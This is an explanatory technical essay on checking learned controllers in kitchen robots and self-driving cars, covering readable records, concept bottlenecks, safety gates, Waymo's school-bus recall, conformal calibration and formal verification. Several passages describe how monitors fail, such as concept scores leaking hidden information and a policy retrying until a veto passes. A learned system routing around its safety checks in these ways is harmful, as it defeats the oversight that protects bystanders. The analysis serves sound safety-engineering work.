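A robot can compute both an embedding and a readable record. In a combined design, the learned parts of the system exchange embeddings, while a further output lists objects, attributes and layout for rules and people to check. For the kitchen robot it might look like this:

```
camera → encoder → embedding → policy → proposed movement → gate → motors
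                       |                                      ↑
                       └→ decoder → record ───────────────────┘
```

The decoder network turns the embedding into lines such as near(child, table). The policy uses the embedding to propose a movement, and the gate compares that movement with the record.

Engineers can train all the learned parts together by adding up two kinds of error:

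```
total error = action error + λ × record error
```

The weight λ sets how much the record counts in training. If λ is 0 and children never affected the demonstrated movements, training does not teach the encoder to keep information about them. With a larger λ, the encoder must keep enough information for the decoder to identify a child, and that information is also available to the policy. The decoder can therefore improve the embedding even if the policy never receives the record. But the policy and the gate still depend on the same encoder, so its errors can affect both.

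### When the decision may use only named concepts

A concept bottleneck is a stricter design. The network first predicts a set of named concepts, such as hot(kettle), and the policy receives nothing else. In the formulas below, z is the embedding, g the decoder, f the policy and r a set of extra numbers without names:

```
combined design                       record = g(z)    action = f(z)
concept bottleneck                    record = g(z)    action = f(record)
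concept bottleneck + side channel     record = g(z)    action = f(record, r)
```

The advantage of the bottleneck is that people can correct it. If the record wrongly contains hot(kettle), an engineer can delete the line, and the policy will choose the action it would choose for a cold kettle. In the combined design, deleting the line may change whether the gate allows the action the policy proposes, but it doesn't change the proposal. The disadvantage of the bottleneck is that a hazard the record has no term for can't affect the action.

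Concept scores can carry information that their names don't describe, which is called leakage. Suppose the vocabulary has no word for the kettle's cord, but the robot does better in training when it slows down for a hanging cord. The network can learn to give near(child, table) a score of 0.90 when the cord is tucked away and 0.94 when it hangs down. A reader would take both scores as "yes", but the policy can learn to slow down above 0.92. It then responds to the cord through a score labelled as the child's nearness to the table.

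A test of the concept's accuracy wouldn't reveal this, because the child is near the table in both cases. But if an engineer edits the record from 0.90 to 1.00 because the child is plainly there, the robot will behave as if the cord were hanging down.

Rounding every score to yes or no before the policy receives it closes this particular route. Twenty scores stored in sixteen bits each can carry up to 320 bits of information, while twenty yes/no values can carry at most 20. But rounding also discards the detector's confidence, which can matter a lot when the robot has to choose a speed. Another option is to train the concept detectors separately from the policy, so that training no longer rewards them for encoding the cord in the child's score. The policy could still learn, for example, that generally low scores mean dim light.

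The side channel deals with missing concepts openly. The policy receives the named concepts plus the unnamed numbers r, which can represent the cord. However, r comes from the same picture and may represent the heat as well. Suppose r is a single number that happens to be 1 whenever the kettle is boiling. Two policies then behave identically on all the training data:

```
slow down = 1 × hot + 0 × r
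slow down = 0 × hot + 1 × r
```

Deleting hot(kettle) changes the first policy's behaviour but not the second's, because the second doesn't use the concept. The training data doesn't favour either policy. Designers can withhold r from some training examples so that the policy has to learn to use the named concepts, much as KE:SAI withheld route points that its planner relied on too heavily.

The driving systems described below all have a side channel, which is usually much wider than the named part. Their readable outputs are therefore weak evidence of why the policy proposed a path, but better evidence of why the gate blocked it. If a rule blocks a path because the record places a child on it, that entry in the record caused the block, whatever the policy was responding to.

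### Waymo's architecture

*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a December 2025 post by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, describes a model with two encoders. The first merges camera, lidar and radar data over time and is built for fast reactions. It outputs embeddings alongside objects and their semantic attributes. The second is a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and then adapted to driving. It handles rare scenes whose meaning matters more than their geometry. Waymo's example is a burning vehicle on a road where the lanes are physically clear. The first encoder might detect no obstacle, while the second can signal that the car should turn round or take another route.

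Both encoders feed Waymo's World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do, produces a detailed map, proposes paths for the car and generates signals for checking those paths. During training, errors pass back from the decoder through both encoders, so the embeddings come to hold information that helps with driving. A separate layer on the car checks the proposed paths before the car follows them.

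Waymo gives three uses for the structured outputs. They let the car check its decisions while driving, they make simulation efficient enough to run at very large scale, and they provide feedback for training and for a "Critic" model that searches driving logs for bad behaviour. Only the check while driving can block a path, so the other two uses would be worthwhile even if it never did.

Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said the company doesn't rely on a readable structure alone because driving isn't a task where engineers can "enumerate a set of variables that are sufficient to be a good driver". He was speaking to Understanding AI for *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. The article speculates that Waymo gives each detected object a learned list of numbers in place of hand-picked attributes. If so, an engineer could count the pedestrians and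 check their positions, but couldn't read off which way one of them was looking.

In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), vice president Srikanth Thirumalai describes the layer that checks the paths as a separate, "AI-based" safety system and a hard backstop. He says it checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, using techniques such as reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI", so it does more than apply fixed rules.

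Some of these checks need no learning. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 15² ÷ (2 × 6), or about 19 metres, to stop, so arithmetic is enough to reject a path that continues towards a wall 15 metres ahead. But determining whether a school bus is still letting children off probably requires a learned component. The guarantee that Bhattarai and Vu describe for a fixed set of rules doesn't extend to that component, because its output, which the rule depends on, can be wrong. Waymo doesn't specify in its posts which checks are formulas and which are learned.

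It is also unclear how independent the layer is. Waymo describes it as independent, but the World Decoder both proposes the paths and supplies signals for validating them. If the layer relies heavily on those signals, an error in interpreting the scene could affect both the proposed path and its validation.

### GM's and Nvidia's versions

Agarwal (2026), in *Compound AI*, describes a similar design at General Motors, where he directs onboard autonomy. Shared encoders produce embeddings, and perception decoders turn these into human-readable tracks (the positions of moving objects over time) and maps. The path generator receives the embeddings as well as the tracks and maps. Guardrails then test the path against physics, drivable space and safety margins. Agarwal calls the guardrails analytical, which suggests formulas more than the learned checking that Waymo describes.

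He also thinks guardrails around an end-to-end model are not enough, because they can reject a bad path but engineers still can't see why the model proposed it, and the model still needs a great deal of data to perform well. In GM's design, the decoded scene also helps during training, for example by penalizing paths that would cross a boundary. Engineers can train and test the decoders separately, which shortens each round of development.

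These engineering arguments are plausible, but Agarwal offers no test figures. He compares modular, end-to-end, guarded end-to-end and compound designs only in terms such as "high" and "low". He also says that the approach is meant for 99% of everyday driving and leaves the rarest situations to other research. A fair share of serious accidents may well happen in those situations.

Nvidia sells computers and software for self-driving cars to many manufacturers. Its *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* presents large unified models, which take in sensor data and output the car's path, as a new era of driving software. It also recommends adding guardrails and good uncertainty estimates to these models, and Nvidia's Halos safety system includes an algorithmic safety layer.

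Nvidia's Matt Cragun told an industry conference in September 2026 that the car runs a classical stack and a reasoning stack side by side, according to Nikkei Business Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026* (2026), a Japanese report on the event. The reasoning stack comes from the Alpamayo family. The newest large model in that family has 34 billion parameters, and Nvidia shrinks it to about 2 billion for use in a car. Each stack proposes a path, and an arbitration layer evaluates both in real time and picks one.

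An arbiter has an advantage over a gate that can only block, because it always has a second path available, and on a motorway taking that path may be much safer than stopping. The gain depends on how well the arbiter chooses. If each stack independently proposes a dangerous path once in 1,000 decisions, both are wrong together once in a million decisions, and exactly one is wrong about twice in 1,000. If the arbiter picks the bad path in 10% of the cases where only one stack is wrong, the car follows a dangerous path about once in 5,000 decisions, almost always because the arbiter chose wrongly. That rate is five times better than one stack alone, but about 200 times worse than with a perfect arbiter.

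### The case for going further end-to-end

Tesla used to build its driving software from explicit modules. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said in a 2025 talk quoted by Understanding AI that the modular software was much easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult". For example, a driver who meets a van parked across half the lane weighs how far to cross the centre line, how close the oncoming traffic is and how long the people behind have been waiting. An engineer who writes this as a formula has to put a number on each consideration, and on hundreds of others in other situations. A network trained on human driving can learn the trade-offs without anyone stating them.

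Wayve, a British company, uses a single model because it expects the network to adjust to new cities and conditions more easily. In an interview quoted by Understanding AI, its chief executive, Alex Kendall, contrasts this with the classical approach of splitting driving into separate parts and writing most of them by hand. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* groups Waabi with Wayve, and describes all three companies as developing networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands and that the companies say can reason in a humanlike way. This approach draws on the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that simple methods trained at larger scale have often overtaken methods with more human design built in.

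End-to-end systems can still produce readable outputs. Waymo's research model EMMA was a single network that mapped camera data directly to paths, detected objects and road layout. According to Nikkei Business Special, Turing, a Japanese company that drives with one model from camera to control, told the September 2026 conference that language matters as an intermediate representation for explaining decisions. A Tesla's screen shows the vehicles and lane lines around the car. But a display made for the driver doesn't necessarily affect the steering, and it protects people only if some part of the system uses it to stop a bad path.

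Wayve's diagram of its system includes a "safety expert sub-system". Understanding AI could find no account of how it works, but connects it with a 2024 post in which Wayve described enriching the latent representations of an emergency reflex. The sub-system sounds like an extra component that works from embeddings, so it might make the car safer without making the system more readable.

Waymo shares more of this outlook than readers of the public argument might expect. Thirumalai writes that the industry's early collection of specialised modules became impossible to maintain, that fewer and larger models are better, and that data should determine what is relevant instead of "brittle human priors". Pomerleau said much the same about ALVINN in 1989. Waymo also trains its network end-to-end, in the sense that errors flow back through all of it. Dragomir Anguelov, a Waymo researcher, has pointed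 out that the phrase describes a way of training, and that a network trained this way can still have modules. He added that there was no consensus on whether there should be only one module.

The disagreement is mainly about whether a single model can be safe enough without named outputs and a separate check. Thirumalai told Axios that Waymo had found "just pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar". Dolgov says a single model makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. According to Understanding AI, such a model can respond slowly and unpredictably, can misjudge exact positions, and is hard to validate. With a separate perception part, engineers who know what was in a scene can check whether the software found all of it.

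Waymo's cars have travelled more than 200 million miles without a human driver, so its judgement deserves weight. But neither the interview nor the post describes the safety standard, the test results or the failed designs. A rival's end-to-end model might do better than the ones Waymo tried. Both sides also have commercial reasons to exaggerate the difference, as the two articles point out. Waymo gains if regulators come to expect its kind of validation, and Wayve raised a billion dollars by promising a new approach.

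Waymo reports a more than ten-fold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers, which is evidence that a car with the combined design can be safe. This result can't show how much the readable structure contributed, because the cars also have lidar, radar, detailed maps, a limited service area and remote staff. A fair comparison would train two systems on the same data with the same sensors and similar computing power, give only one of them named outputs and a separate check, and drive both for long enough to count serious errors. No public comparison of this kind appears to exist. The closest evidence comes from benchmark experiments that change one part of a small system, but these experiments are too small to reveal rare accidents.

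### Passing stopped school buses

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children. A stopped American school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on a hinged arm, and drivers must wait until the lights are off and the sign is folded back. This rule is among the easiest traffic rules to write down, so the case is a good test of a design that keeps a readable structure for checking.

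The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an investigation in October. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta. The car came out of a side street beside the bus and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued past the extended stop sign on the other side.

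Most of the known violations were in Austin, Texas. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the school district there documented 19, including one in which the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the road. By late January 2026, Waymo had at least two dozen violations in the city, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

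Waymo explained the cause when it recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December. Its account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software includes features that keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. While waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes concluded that the car might be in the way of that bus or of another priority vehicle, and that it should therefore move on. In the notation used for the kitchen robot, two rules were in conflict:

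```
stop_arm_out(bus)     →  stay stopped
in_the_way(car, bus)  →  move on
```

The notation is only an illustration, since Waymo didn't publish the form the logic takes in its software. According to the filing, the features for making way had existed before without causing this behaviour, which appeared only with a software release dated 20 August. That release changed how the car predicts what other road users intend to do. Because of the new predictions, the software wrongly classified the car as obstructing someone, and the second rule then took priority.

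Perception seems to have worked in these cases, because the cars had stopped or were stopping for the bus. The first error was in prediction. The second was a decision rule that gave a guess about another driver's intentions priority over a visible stop sign. Waymo's fix addressed that rule, so making way no longer takes priority over waiting for the bus.

The new prediction method might even have been more accurate on average. Suppose that in one scene the old method put the chance that the driver of a waiting bus wanted to pull out at 0.45, and the new one puts it at 0.55. If the car gives way whenever the chance is above 0.5, this small change reverses what the car does. A test of the prediction module on its own might show an improvement, and a test of the rule with the old predictions would show no problem. Engineers would have to test the new predictions and the rule together around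 school buses.

Detecting such a fault in testing takes many encounters. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault over about seven weeks and says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If that means 2,000 a week, there was one citation in roughly 1,200 encounters. At that rate, a test with 500 encounters would have missed the fault about two times in three, and a test would need about 3,600 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The true fault rate was probably higher, since police and cameras don't record every violation and many of the encounters may not have involved a bus with its stop arm out.

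The layer that checks each path evidently didn't stop these cars. The recall filing doesn't mention the layer, so the reason is unclear. It may not yet have had a rule about school buses, since Waymo's December 2025 post describes it only as verifying paths, and the mention of traffic laws dates from August 2026. Or it may have had the rule along with the exception for making way, or received the same mistaken prediction. No collision resulted, and Waymo reported that the sensors and the functions for avoiding people and collisions kept working as the cars drove past. A layer that checked only whether a path was about to hit someone would have approved most of these paths, because the road directly ahead was clear.

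### What the readable outputs were good for

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October, and on 30 October, 38 days after the first case, Waymo decided to send out a fix. The structured outputs probably made this easier, since the explanation depends on named things such as a predicted intention and a priority vehicle, but an outsider can't tell how much they helped.

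NHTSA requested the same kind of information in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter of 3 December. The agency told Waymo to supply video of each incident alongside synchronised drawings of the car's planned paths, the paths it predicted for other road users, and their speeds. Where these didn't fully explain the behaviour, Waymo had to add views of perception, planning or whatever else had influenced the decision. A company that kept only embeddings would have to build a decoder and defend its accuracy before it could answer such a request.

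The letter also included a question about what part remote assistance plays when a car decides whether to pass a bus. Less than six weeks later, on the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with flashing lights and two extended stop arms. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

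The car sent a readable question about the fact that mattered, and a worker answered it incorrectly. The software then acted correctly on the false answer, as a rule gate does when its detector is wrong. NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause. The worker may have had a poor view or misunderstood the question. Waymo may also have given a single answer too much control over a car that had already stopped.

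Other incidents may have had another cause. An Austin school official told School Transportation News (*Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*) that some cars hadn't stopped at all before reaching the bus. The fault in the recall concerns only cars that were stopped or stopping, so it doesn't obviously explain these incidents. A Waymo spokesperson told The Independent that the company and the school district had also collected data together on the buses' light patterns, which suggests that perception was at least a suspected cause.

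The recall hasn't settled the matter. Five violations came after Waymo told the district, in a letter of 5 November, that the updates were in place. Some of those cars may still have had the old software, because the update didn't reach the whole fleet until 17 November. Old software can't explain the January incident, and NTSB is investigating another from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the reported incidents came after the fix. The fault had been on the road for only about two months before the fix, so this doesn't mean the fix made things worse. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. NHTSA has yet to "identify the causes" of the later incidents, in the words of its filing, quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis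 are still running school bus stop signs*.

A designer could give the checking layer a rule that depends on no prediction at all:

```
G ( stop_arm_out(bus) → ¬ pass(car, bus) )
```

Under this rule the car may never pass a bus while its stop arm is out, whatever the software predicts the bus driver wants. The rule would have blocked the cars that stopped and then set off, if the layer had its own reliable detector for the arm. But a bus can break down with its arm extended, and the car would then wait behind it indefinitely. Somebody has to be able to lift the rule, so the system would again depend on the remote worker. Waymo could require a second person to confirm whenever the worker's "No" contradicts the car's detector, and give that person a different camera view so that one blurred video doesn't mislead them both.

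## When a learned perceptual input could be accepted directly

The stop-arm rule works only if a learned detector detects the arm reliably. Every camera-based gate described so far depends on a learned component, so engineers have to decide how much authority to give each learned input and what evidence to require. In the kitchen, an engineer could let a classifier that reads the camera embedding stop the robot arm, approve a movement that the rules would otherwise block, or set the arm's speed, and a mistake would have different consequences in each role.

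### Letting the classifier only add vetoes

The most cautious arrangement gives the classifier no power to approve anything. The rules and the classifier both check each proposed action, and the robot moves only if both allow it. Let A be the set of actions the rules allow, B the set the classifier allows, and U the set of unsafe actions. The robot can then carry out only actions in both A and B, written A ∩ B, and:

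```
A ∩ B  ⊆  A          therefore          U ∩ A ∩ B  ⊆  U ∩ A
```

An action must pass both the rules and the classifier, so adding the classifier can't increase the number of unsafe approvals. Suppose the policy proposes 200 movements in a day and the rules allow 190, of which three are unsafe. A good classifier might block two of those three, and even one that blocks 50 movements at random would leave at most three. Engineers can rely on this without knowing how the classifier works or how accurate it is.

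The argument assumes that the policy makes the same proposals with and without the classifier, but the policy may respond to a veto by proposing something else. Suppose 1% of the proposals that pass the rules are unsafe, and a retrained encoder has reversed the classifier's scores, so the classifier blocks 90% of safe proposals and only 10% of unsafe ones. If the policy keeps trying until something passes, 8.3% of the movements the robot carries out will be unsafe. Having the robot stop and ask for help after a set number of retries reduces this risk.

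### When stopping is dangerous

Another problem with the veto argument is that blocking an action can itself cause harm. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) call emergency braking on an empty highway clearly unacceptable, and they admit that safety interventions are a problem when they are themselves risky. A robot that freezes while holding a full kettle above a child poses a similar risk.

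In the earlier example of rare hazards, 95 of the classifier's 5,090 alarms were real. Suppose each of those 95 hazards would have injured someone, and each stop has a probability s of causing an equally bad injury. The stops then prevent 95 injuries and cause an average of 5,090 × s, so they do more harm than good if s is above about 1.9%. The value of s is close to zero when the gripper is empty and over a table, but it could easily exceed 1.9% when the robot is holding boiling water above a child.

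Designers can replace stopping with a backup manoeuvre. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) calls a state recoverable if the backup, started from there, avoids every failure and ends somewhere the robot can safely stay. It proves that a robot in a recoverable state is still in one after a step of the backup. Vetoing an action and running the backup is therefore safe as long as the robot has only carried out actions that lead to recoverable states.

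Their proof assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. This holds in their test, where a simulated ball brakes in a maze with fixed walls, but it can fail around a child, who may walk towards a robot as it backs away. For the kettle, the backup might be to hold it level, move away from the nearest person and set it down. The designer would have to show that this works from every position in which a veto could occur. It would also help to run the classifier before the robot lifts the kettle, when stopping is still harmless.

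### Counting missed hazards

A classifier that can only veto needs little evidence about its misses, because the rules still apply. Much more depends on the misses if it replaces a rule or approves something the rules would block. Let p be the miss rate, the share of hazardous cases that the classifier allows. If it misses none of n independent hazardous cases, the calculation used earlier for accident-free deliveries gives an upper limit for p with 95% confidence:

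```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05        p ≈ 3 / n
```

The 3 in the 3/n bound comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 30 hazards without a miss, engineers can say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 10%. To claim a miss rate below one in 10,000, they need 30,000 hazards without a miss. If the classifier misses one, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and they need about 47,000 hazards to make the same claim.

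Engineers can stage hazards instead of waiting for them. If one decision in 1,000 is hazardous, collecting 30,000 hazards in ordinary operation would take 30 million decisions. Staging one every two minutes would produce the same number in 1,000 hours, which could be feasible for a company.

However, the cases must be independent. If engineers take 30,000 frames from 100 staged scenes and the classifier gets the frames in each scene either all right or all wrong, they have only 100 cases and can't claim a miss rate below 3%. The staged hazards must also resemble the real ones. Jackson and colleagues point out that a statistical safety record is no longer valid once the code changes, so each retrained encoder must be tested on the 30,000 cases again.

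### Setting the threshold with conformal calibration

The 3/n rule tests a classifier whose threshold is already fixed. Conformal calibration sets the threshold from known hazards that nobody used in training. In the version that Mootz and colleagues use, the engineer chooses a permitted miss rate δ, calculates the classifier's risk score for each of n hazards, and sets the threshold τ as follows:

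```
k = δ × (n + 1), rounded down
τ = the k-th smallest of the n scores
block the action if its score ≥ τ
```

With 99 hazards and a permitted miss rate of 5%, k is 5. If the five lowest scores are 0.08, 0.11, 0.19, 0.23 and 0.31, the threshold is 0.31. A new hazard of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and the gate misses it only if it ranks among the lowest five, so the probability of a miss is 5%. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) applies conformal calibration to a problem similar to the kettle example, deciding when a robot's planned movements are so likely to spill a bottle that a fallback controller should take over.

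If n is less than 1/δ − 1, k is zero and the method can't set a threshold, so the gate has to block everything. A miss rate of 2% therefore requires at least 49 hazards, and a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999.

This is a third of what the 3/n rule requires, because conformal calibration gives a weaker guarantee. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) notes that catching 30 dangers out of 30 doesn't prove that a fixed warning system has a miss rate under 5%, yet the paper's method can guarantee 5% from about 30 examples. That guarantee applies to the average miss rate over all the sets of examples that engineers might have collected. With 49 independent hazards and δ at 2%, the average miss rate is 2%, but there is a 37% chance that the threshold the engineers actually got has a higher one. With 95% confidence, they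 can claim only that this threshold's miss rate is below about 6%, which is the 3/49 given by the 3/n rule.

A manufacturer that calibrates one gate and installs it in every robot has drawn only one set of examples, so I think it should rely on the 3/n figure. Luo and colleagues make the related point that a driver who will face at most one collision can rely on the guarantee as stated, but a company with a large fleet also has to consider whether many warnings could fail together. In two driving datasets, they found little correlation between failures.

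A gate that must meet a strict miss-rate target with few hazard examples is almost useless. Luo and colleagues prove that if a warning system uses only the ranking of scores and guarantees a miss rate of ε from n hazards, it must raise false alarms on at least 1 − (n + 1)ε of safe cases. With 99 hazards and a target of one in 10,000, it would block at least 99% of the robot's safe movements. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a variant that makes better use of scarce examples by not setting any aside for calibration.

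Conformal calibration also assumes that the new hazard and the calibration hazards are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Hazards staged with a doll and hazards involving a real child are probably not exchangeable. Even when the assumption holds, a low average miss rate can hide a much higher rate for one kind of hazard. Mootz and colleagues found this in their maze, where they set δ to 2% and put a block in a random place in each run, in view of the camera. A classifier that used the planner's own embedding missed 1.8% of all hazards, as intended, but 15.3% of those caused by the block.

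The planner's encoder had dropped the block from the embedding. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the same movement was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other, but the classifier classified both scenes the same way every time. Most of the hazards must have involved the walls, which never move, so the classifier could still meet the 2% target, but it blocked 30% of safe actions. A second encoder, trained only to predict safety from the same images, missed 2.9% of the block's hazards and blocked 16% of safe actions. With this filter, the planner reached 72% of its reachable goals, compared with 39% when the filter used the planner's embedding.

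For the kitchen, engineers should therefore calibrate separately on hazards that involve a child, which requires enough examples of them. They should also calibrate on actions the policy actually proposes, because the guarantee in the maze covers random movements. Mootz and colleagues leave the planner's proposals to future work.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A robot can also run a detector for scenes unlike its training data. *VLA-FAIL* uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far the policy's last-layer embedding is from the embeddings of the data used to adapt the policy to its tasks. If the embedding were a single number that averaged 2 in those data, with a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 4 would be four standard deviations away. The Mahalanobis distance extends this calculation to thousands of numbers and accounts for the ones that usually rise and fall together.

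The threshold is harder to justify. *FailureSpot* (2026) sets its alarm threshold using successful runs of familiar tasks, and *VLA-Scope* (2026) lists several other detectors calibrated on successful runs. Like the threshold in UNISafe, a threshold set this way limits false alarms but not misses. Engineers cannot collect a representative sample of unforeseen situations, so they can measure misses only for the kinds of novelty they test.

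Filters that measure unfamiliarity can miss many unsafe states. In the car test where UNISafe recognised 95% of the unsafe states, Seo and colleagues also tested a filter that considered only how unusual the predicted embedding was. It recognised 56%, while one that considered the embedding and the action together recognised 87%. The embedding alone works poorly because a world model can turn an unfamiliar situation into a familiar-looking embedding. Similarly, moving the block in the maze hardly changed the planner's embedding.

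An alarm is also less informative when the task is new. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, a classifier on a real robot identified the correct failure type at its first alarm 54% of the time on familiar tasks but only 22% on new ones, where random guessing would be right 20% of the time. On a new task, the robot could use such an alarm to stop, but not to choose a remedy. It should also never treat the absence of an alarm as permission to proceed, because a detector can miss a problem when its encoder makes an unusual scene look ordinary.

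### Recovering readable facts from an embedding

Engineers can try to find out what an embedding encodes by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a named fact from the embedding. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) describes two probes for every layer of a VLA. One predicts which of 224 statements about objects are true, such as whether one object is on another or a container is open. The other does the same for 12 statements about the action, such as whether the robot has grasped something. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025), Molinari, Nevali and colleagues found that probes could also partly predict how the scene changes from one step to the next.

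Even if a probe can recover near(child, table) from an embedding, the policy may ignore that fact. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, c for whether a child is near the table and t for the tilt of the kettle's handle, and the policy sets the robot's speed to 0.5 × t. A probe can read c perfectly, but the robot moves at the same speed whether or not the child is there.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) uses a test for this problem, which removes the probed information and checks whether the behaviour changes. If w is the list of weights that the probe uses, the edited embedding is:

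```
e′ = e − ((w · e) / (w · w)) × w
```

In the example, w is (1, 0), so the edit turns (1, 0.8) into (0, 0.8). The speed stays at 0.4, so this policy doesn't use c. As with the edits to written reasoning described earlier, the test is evidence of use only if the behaviour changes in the right way. A negative result is less conclusive in a real network, which may encode the child in a second place that the edit doesn't change.

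*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that being able to read a quantity doesn't guarantee being able to control it. An ordinary probe read the current positions of mugs well, but pushing the embedding in the probe's direction often moved the quantity the wrong way. The probe was also poor at predicting where the mugs would be after the robot's next few movements. It scored 0.64 and 0.62 for the heights of two mugs, while a probe that took the planned action into account scored 0.95 and 0.96. A gate would probably need a probe that accounts for the action, because a gate depends on what will be true after a movement.

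What a probe can read also depends on where the engineer attaches it. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) proposes measuring how readable the correct answer is in the part of a VLA that interprets the scene and in the part that generates movement, to see how much is lost between the two. In *From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026), training a model for action made depth harder to read from its last layer. Removing the output of some late components raised the score from 0.506 to 0.584, so part of the information was still recoverable. These figures come from single training runs of the probes, and they measure readability, not how well the robot moves.

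If a probe supplies near(child, table) to a written rule that gates the policy's actions, the rule works whether or not the policy itself uses that fact. But the probe is then another learned detector, so its miss rate must also be measured, and it shares the policy's encoder. A good probe result is a much weaker reason to trust the policy without the gate, because the policy may not use the fact.

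### Evidence that a small program can check

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. Jackson and colleagues apply this idea to self-driving cars. In their design, called certified control, the complex main software has to send a certificate with each proposed action. The certificate contains sensor readings and sometimes an interpretation of them. The sensor digitally signs the readings so that no other software can forge them. A small monitor then checks whether the readings support the action.

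Their main example is permission to keep driving in falling snow. A lidar measures points where its beam hits something, and the main software has to leave out the points that come from snowflakes. The monitor doesn't try to recognise snow. It checks that:

- every remaining point is at least the car's stopping distance away
- the points reach across the whole width and height of the lane
- the gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a set limit

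Each distant lidar point shows that the beam travelled that far without hitting anything. If the points are dense enough, there can be no obstacle within the stopping distance that is both taller and wider than the gaps between them. Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, using thin plastic cables to represent fallen branches. When they made the car's main software wrongly discard the points from the cables, the missing points left a gap and the monitor rejected the certificate. When they used confetti to represent snow and there was enough clear space ahead, the monitor let the car continue.

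The monitor had 32 lines of code, and the software that prepared the certificates had 2,162. The researchers proved by hand that the monitor's code was correct, and used an automated solver to check the argument about gaps for rows of up to 100 points. The snow filter, which could be a neural network in another car, could therefore fail without making the monitor approve a blocked lane.

The proof still depends on the lidar, brakes and steering working. A tall, thin pole can fit between the lidar points, and a paper bag looks the same to the lidar as a rock of the same size. A certificate also needs a safety claim that someone can state in terms of sensor readings, which is why Jackson and colleagues contrast their approach with networks that go straight from sensors to steering. The car will stop on a clear road if the main software fails to assemble a good certificate.

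The kitchen robot could use this kind of certificate for the space its arm is about to sweep through. With depth readings no more than five centimetres apart, the checker could establish that nothing as large as a child is in the way, without having to recognise a child. The readings would not show whether a child is about to walk in, so the robot would need a wide margin and new readings many times a second.

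### Proofs about camera-based controllers

Formal verification tries to prove that a controller is safe in every situation covered by a mathematical model. This is difficult for a controller that works from a camera, because the safety properties to be proved are themselves hard to define in terms of images, as *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) notes. According to *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026), few studies handle camera images directly. Many replace the camera with a simpler model that generates the picture for each position of the car or aircraft, and then prove properties of that model.

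*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) points out that the model needs to match the real camera only in what the controller responds to. For example, the model can get the sky wrong if the controller ignores it.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) illustrates how far such proofs reach. Its test case is a simulated car that must brake before a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance to the obstacle from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and another sets the brakes. The researchers divided all combinations of distance (up to 60 metres) and speed (up to 30 metres per second) into 10,000 cells. A cell counts as verified only if the car stops in time from every state in it, for every image the camera model can produce.

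| Camera model | Verified safe | Contains a failure | Undecided | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, from earlier work | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 GPU-hours |
| Colour, new | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 GPU-hours |

The number of failures overstates the controller's shortcomings, because no controller could have stopped the simulated car in roughly 3,150 of the 10,000 cells. At full braking, the car slows by about 7.9 metres per second squared, so it needs 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. The earlier method left 38% of the greyscale cells undecided, so deciding all of them is real progress.

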